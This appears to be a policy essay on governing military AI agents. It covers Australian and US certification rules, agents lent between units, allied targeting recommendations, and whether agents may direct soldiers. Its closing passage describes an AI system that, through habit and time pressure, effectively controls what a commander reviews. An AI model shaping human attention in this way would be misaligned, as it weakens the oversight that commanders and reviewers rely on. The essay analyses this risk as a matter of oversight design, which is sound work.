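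The Cove proposes a table that Australia could use to set its standards. It would combine five phases of targeting, from surveillance to assessing the effects, with three speeds of decision and three roles for AI: supporting a decision, recommending an action, and recommending an action and then carrying it out. Each of the 45 resulting boxes would hold its own procedure, which The Cove leaves for the defence department to write. Each box would also need to name the lowest rank that can authorise its procedure. The table would cover only targeting, so agents that move supplies or people would need a similar one.

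### What happens when an agent changes hands?

These texts do not settle whether an agent lent to another unit keeps its original level of autonomy or takes on the one used by its new unit. For example, a brigade might let its supply agent choose routes freely, then lend it to a neighbour that requires every agent to get its routes approved. The agent may also keep following instructions from its old commander. If it was told to avoid a certain road, it may go on avoiding it after the reason has gone, and its new commander may not know why.

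When a unit is attached to a new commander, armies define what that commander may order it to do. A similar handover for an AI agent would list its current limits, model version, known faults and every instruction still in force. Except in missile defence, the stricter of the two units' settings should apply until the new commander has heard a back-brief and chosen a level of control, which usually takes only a few minutes.

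Commanders working with allies may also have to decide quickly whose standard applies to an AI recommendation. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from a partner's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Nobody has a prepared answer, so the commander improvises a check with the partner's intelligence staff, then authorises the strike.

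The confidence score reflects how much weight the model gives its answer and does not measure how much human checking either country requires. A strike that meets the partner's standard can still break the rules of engagement that bind an Australian officer.

The Cove suggests a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the standard the partner's tool follows. That question is sound, but the officer in the story would have only six seconds for each of the five. Allies could settle most of them before the operation. For instance, they could agree that any tool shared with Australian forces will display the standard it follows and the date of its last update. That would leave the 90 seconds for considering the target.

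Directive 3000.09 requires American officials to approve the sale or transfer of autonomous weapons to other countries. This requirement does not settle which country's level of control applies when the United States and the recipient country use the weapon at the same time.

### Who certifies an agent?

The three senior officials in effect certify the design of autonomous weapons outside the exempt uses, and the armed services certify the operators. The directive gives nobody an equivalent duty for the fuel-planning agent. NSPM-11 called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. Standard tests would help, but someone would still have to decide what score is good enough for each task and formally approve that threshold.

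Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that a change to a weapon in service has not weakened its critical safety features. Senior officials must review the weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A working group can advise on borderline cases if a service asks. This division is sensible for a missile that gets new software every few years. But an agent built on a commercial model might get a new version every two months, and each time someone would have to judge whether it still fell within the earlier approval, probably without knowing exactly what the company had changed.

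Australia has a similar gap. Its policy commits it to a legal review when it acquires a weapon, and The Cove calls for a further review whenever the model behind a targeting tool is updated, retrained or replaced. Reviewing every update in full would be slow, but with no reviews the agent in service would gradually become a different system from the one the lawyers approved.

An agent also includes the tools and data connected to its model. The fuel planner might use a model, a map and an ordering system that each passed their own tests, yet send tankers to a closed depot because the map and the ordering system use different names for the same place. Whoever certifies the agent has to test the whole combination, and test it again when a unit connects a new tool.

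### May an agent direct humans?

Suppose the fuel-planning agent tells a driver to leave at 0400 by the northern road, and the driver knows engineers closed the road an hour ago. The driver can ignore the message if it is advice, but if it is an order, ignoring it means disobeying someone the rules do not identify.

NSPM-11 implies that any authority behind an AI agent's message must come from a human, since authority passes through individuals. Australian doctrine likewise allows only humans to command. An army could apply both by requiring every such message to name the officer who authorised it. A driver who found the road closed could then call that officer, and a court would know whose order it was. The officer would have to accept responsibility for messages they had not read, which is a good reason to limit what the agent may tell people to do. It might be allowed to schedule deliveries,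 for example, but not to send anyone into an area under fire.

In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had put an AI commander in charge of forces in computer war games. This was laboratory work, so it is not evidence that Chinese forces let AI command people in the field.

Formal authority may matter less than habit. A driver who has followed 200 correct messages will probably follow the next one without calling anyone to check, whatever its formal status. A commander who has a few seconds to veto each strike an AI proposes could fall into the same habit. Even though the commander is formally in charge, the AI system controls what the commander looks at, in what order and for how long.
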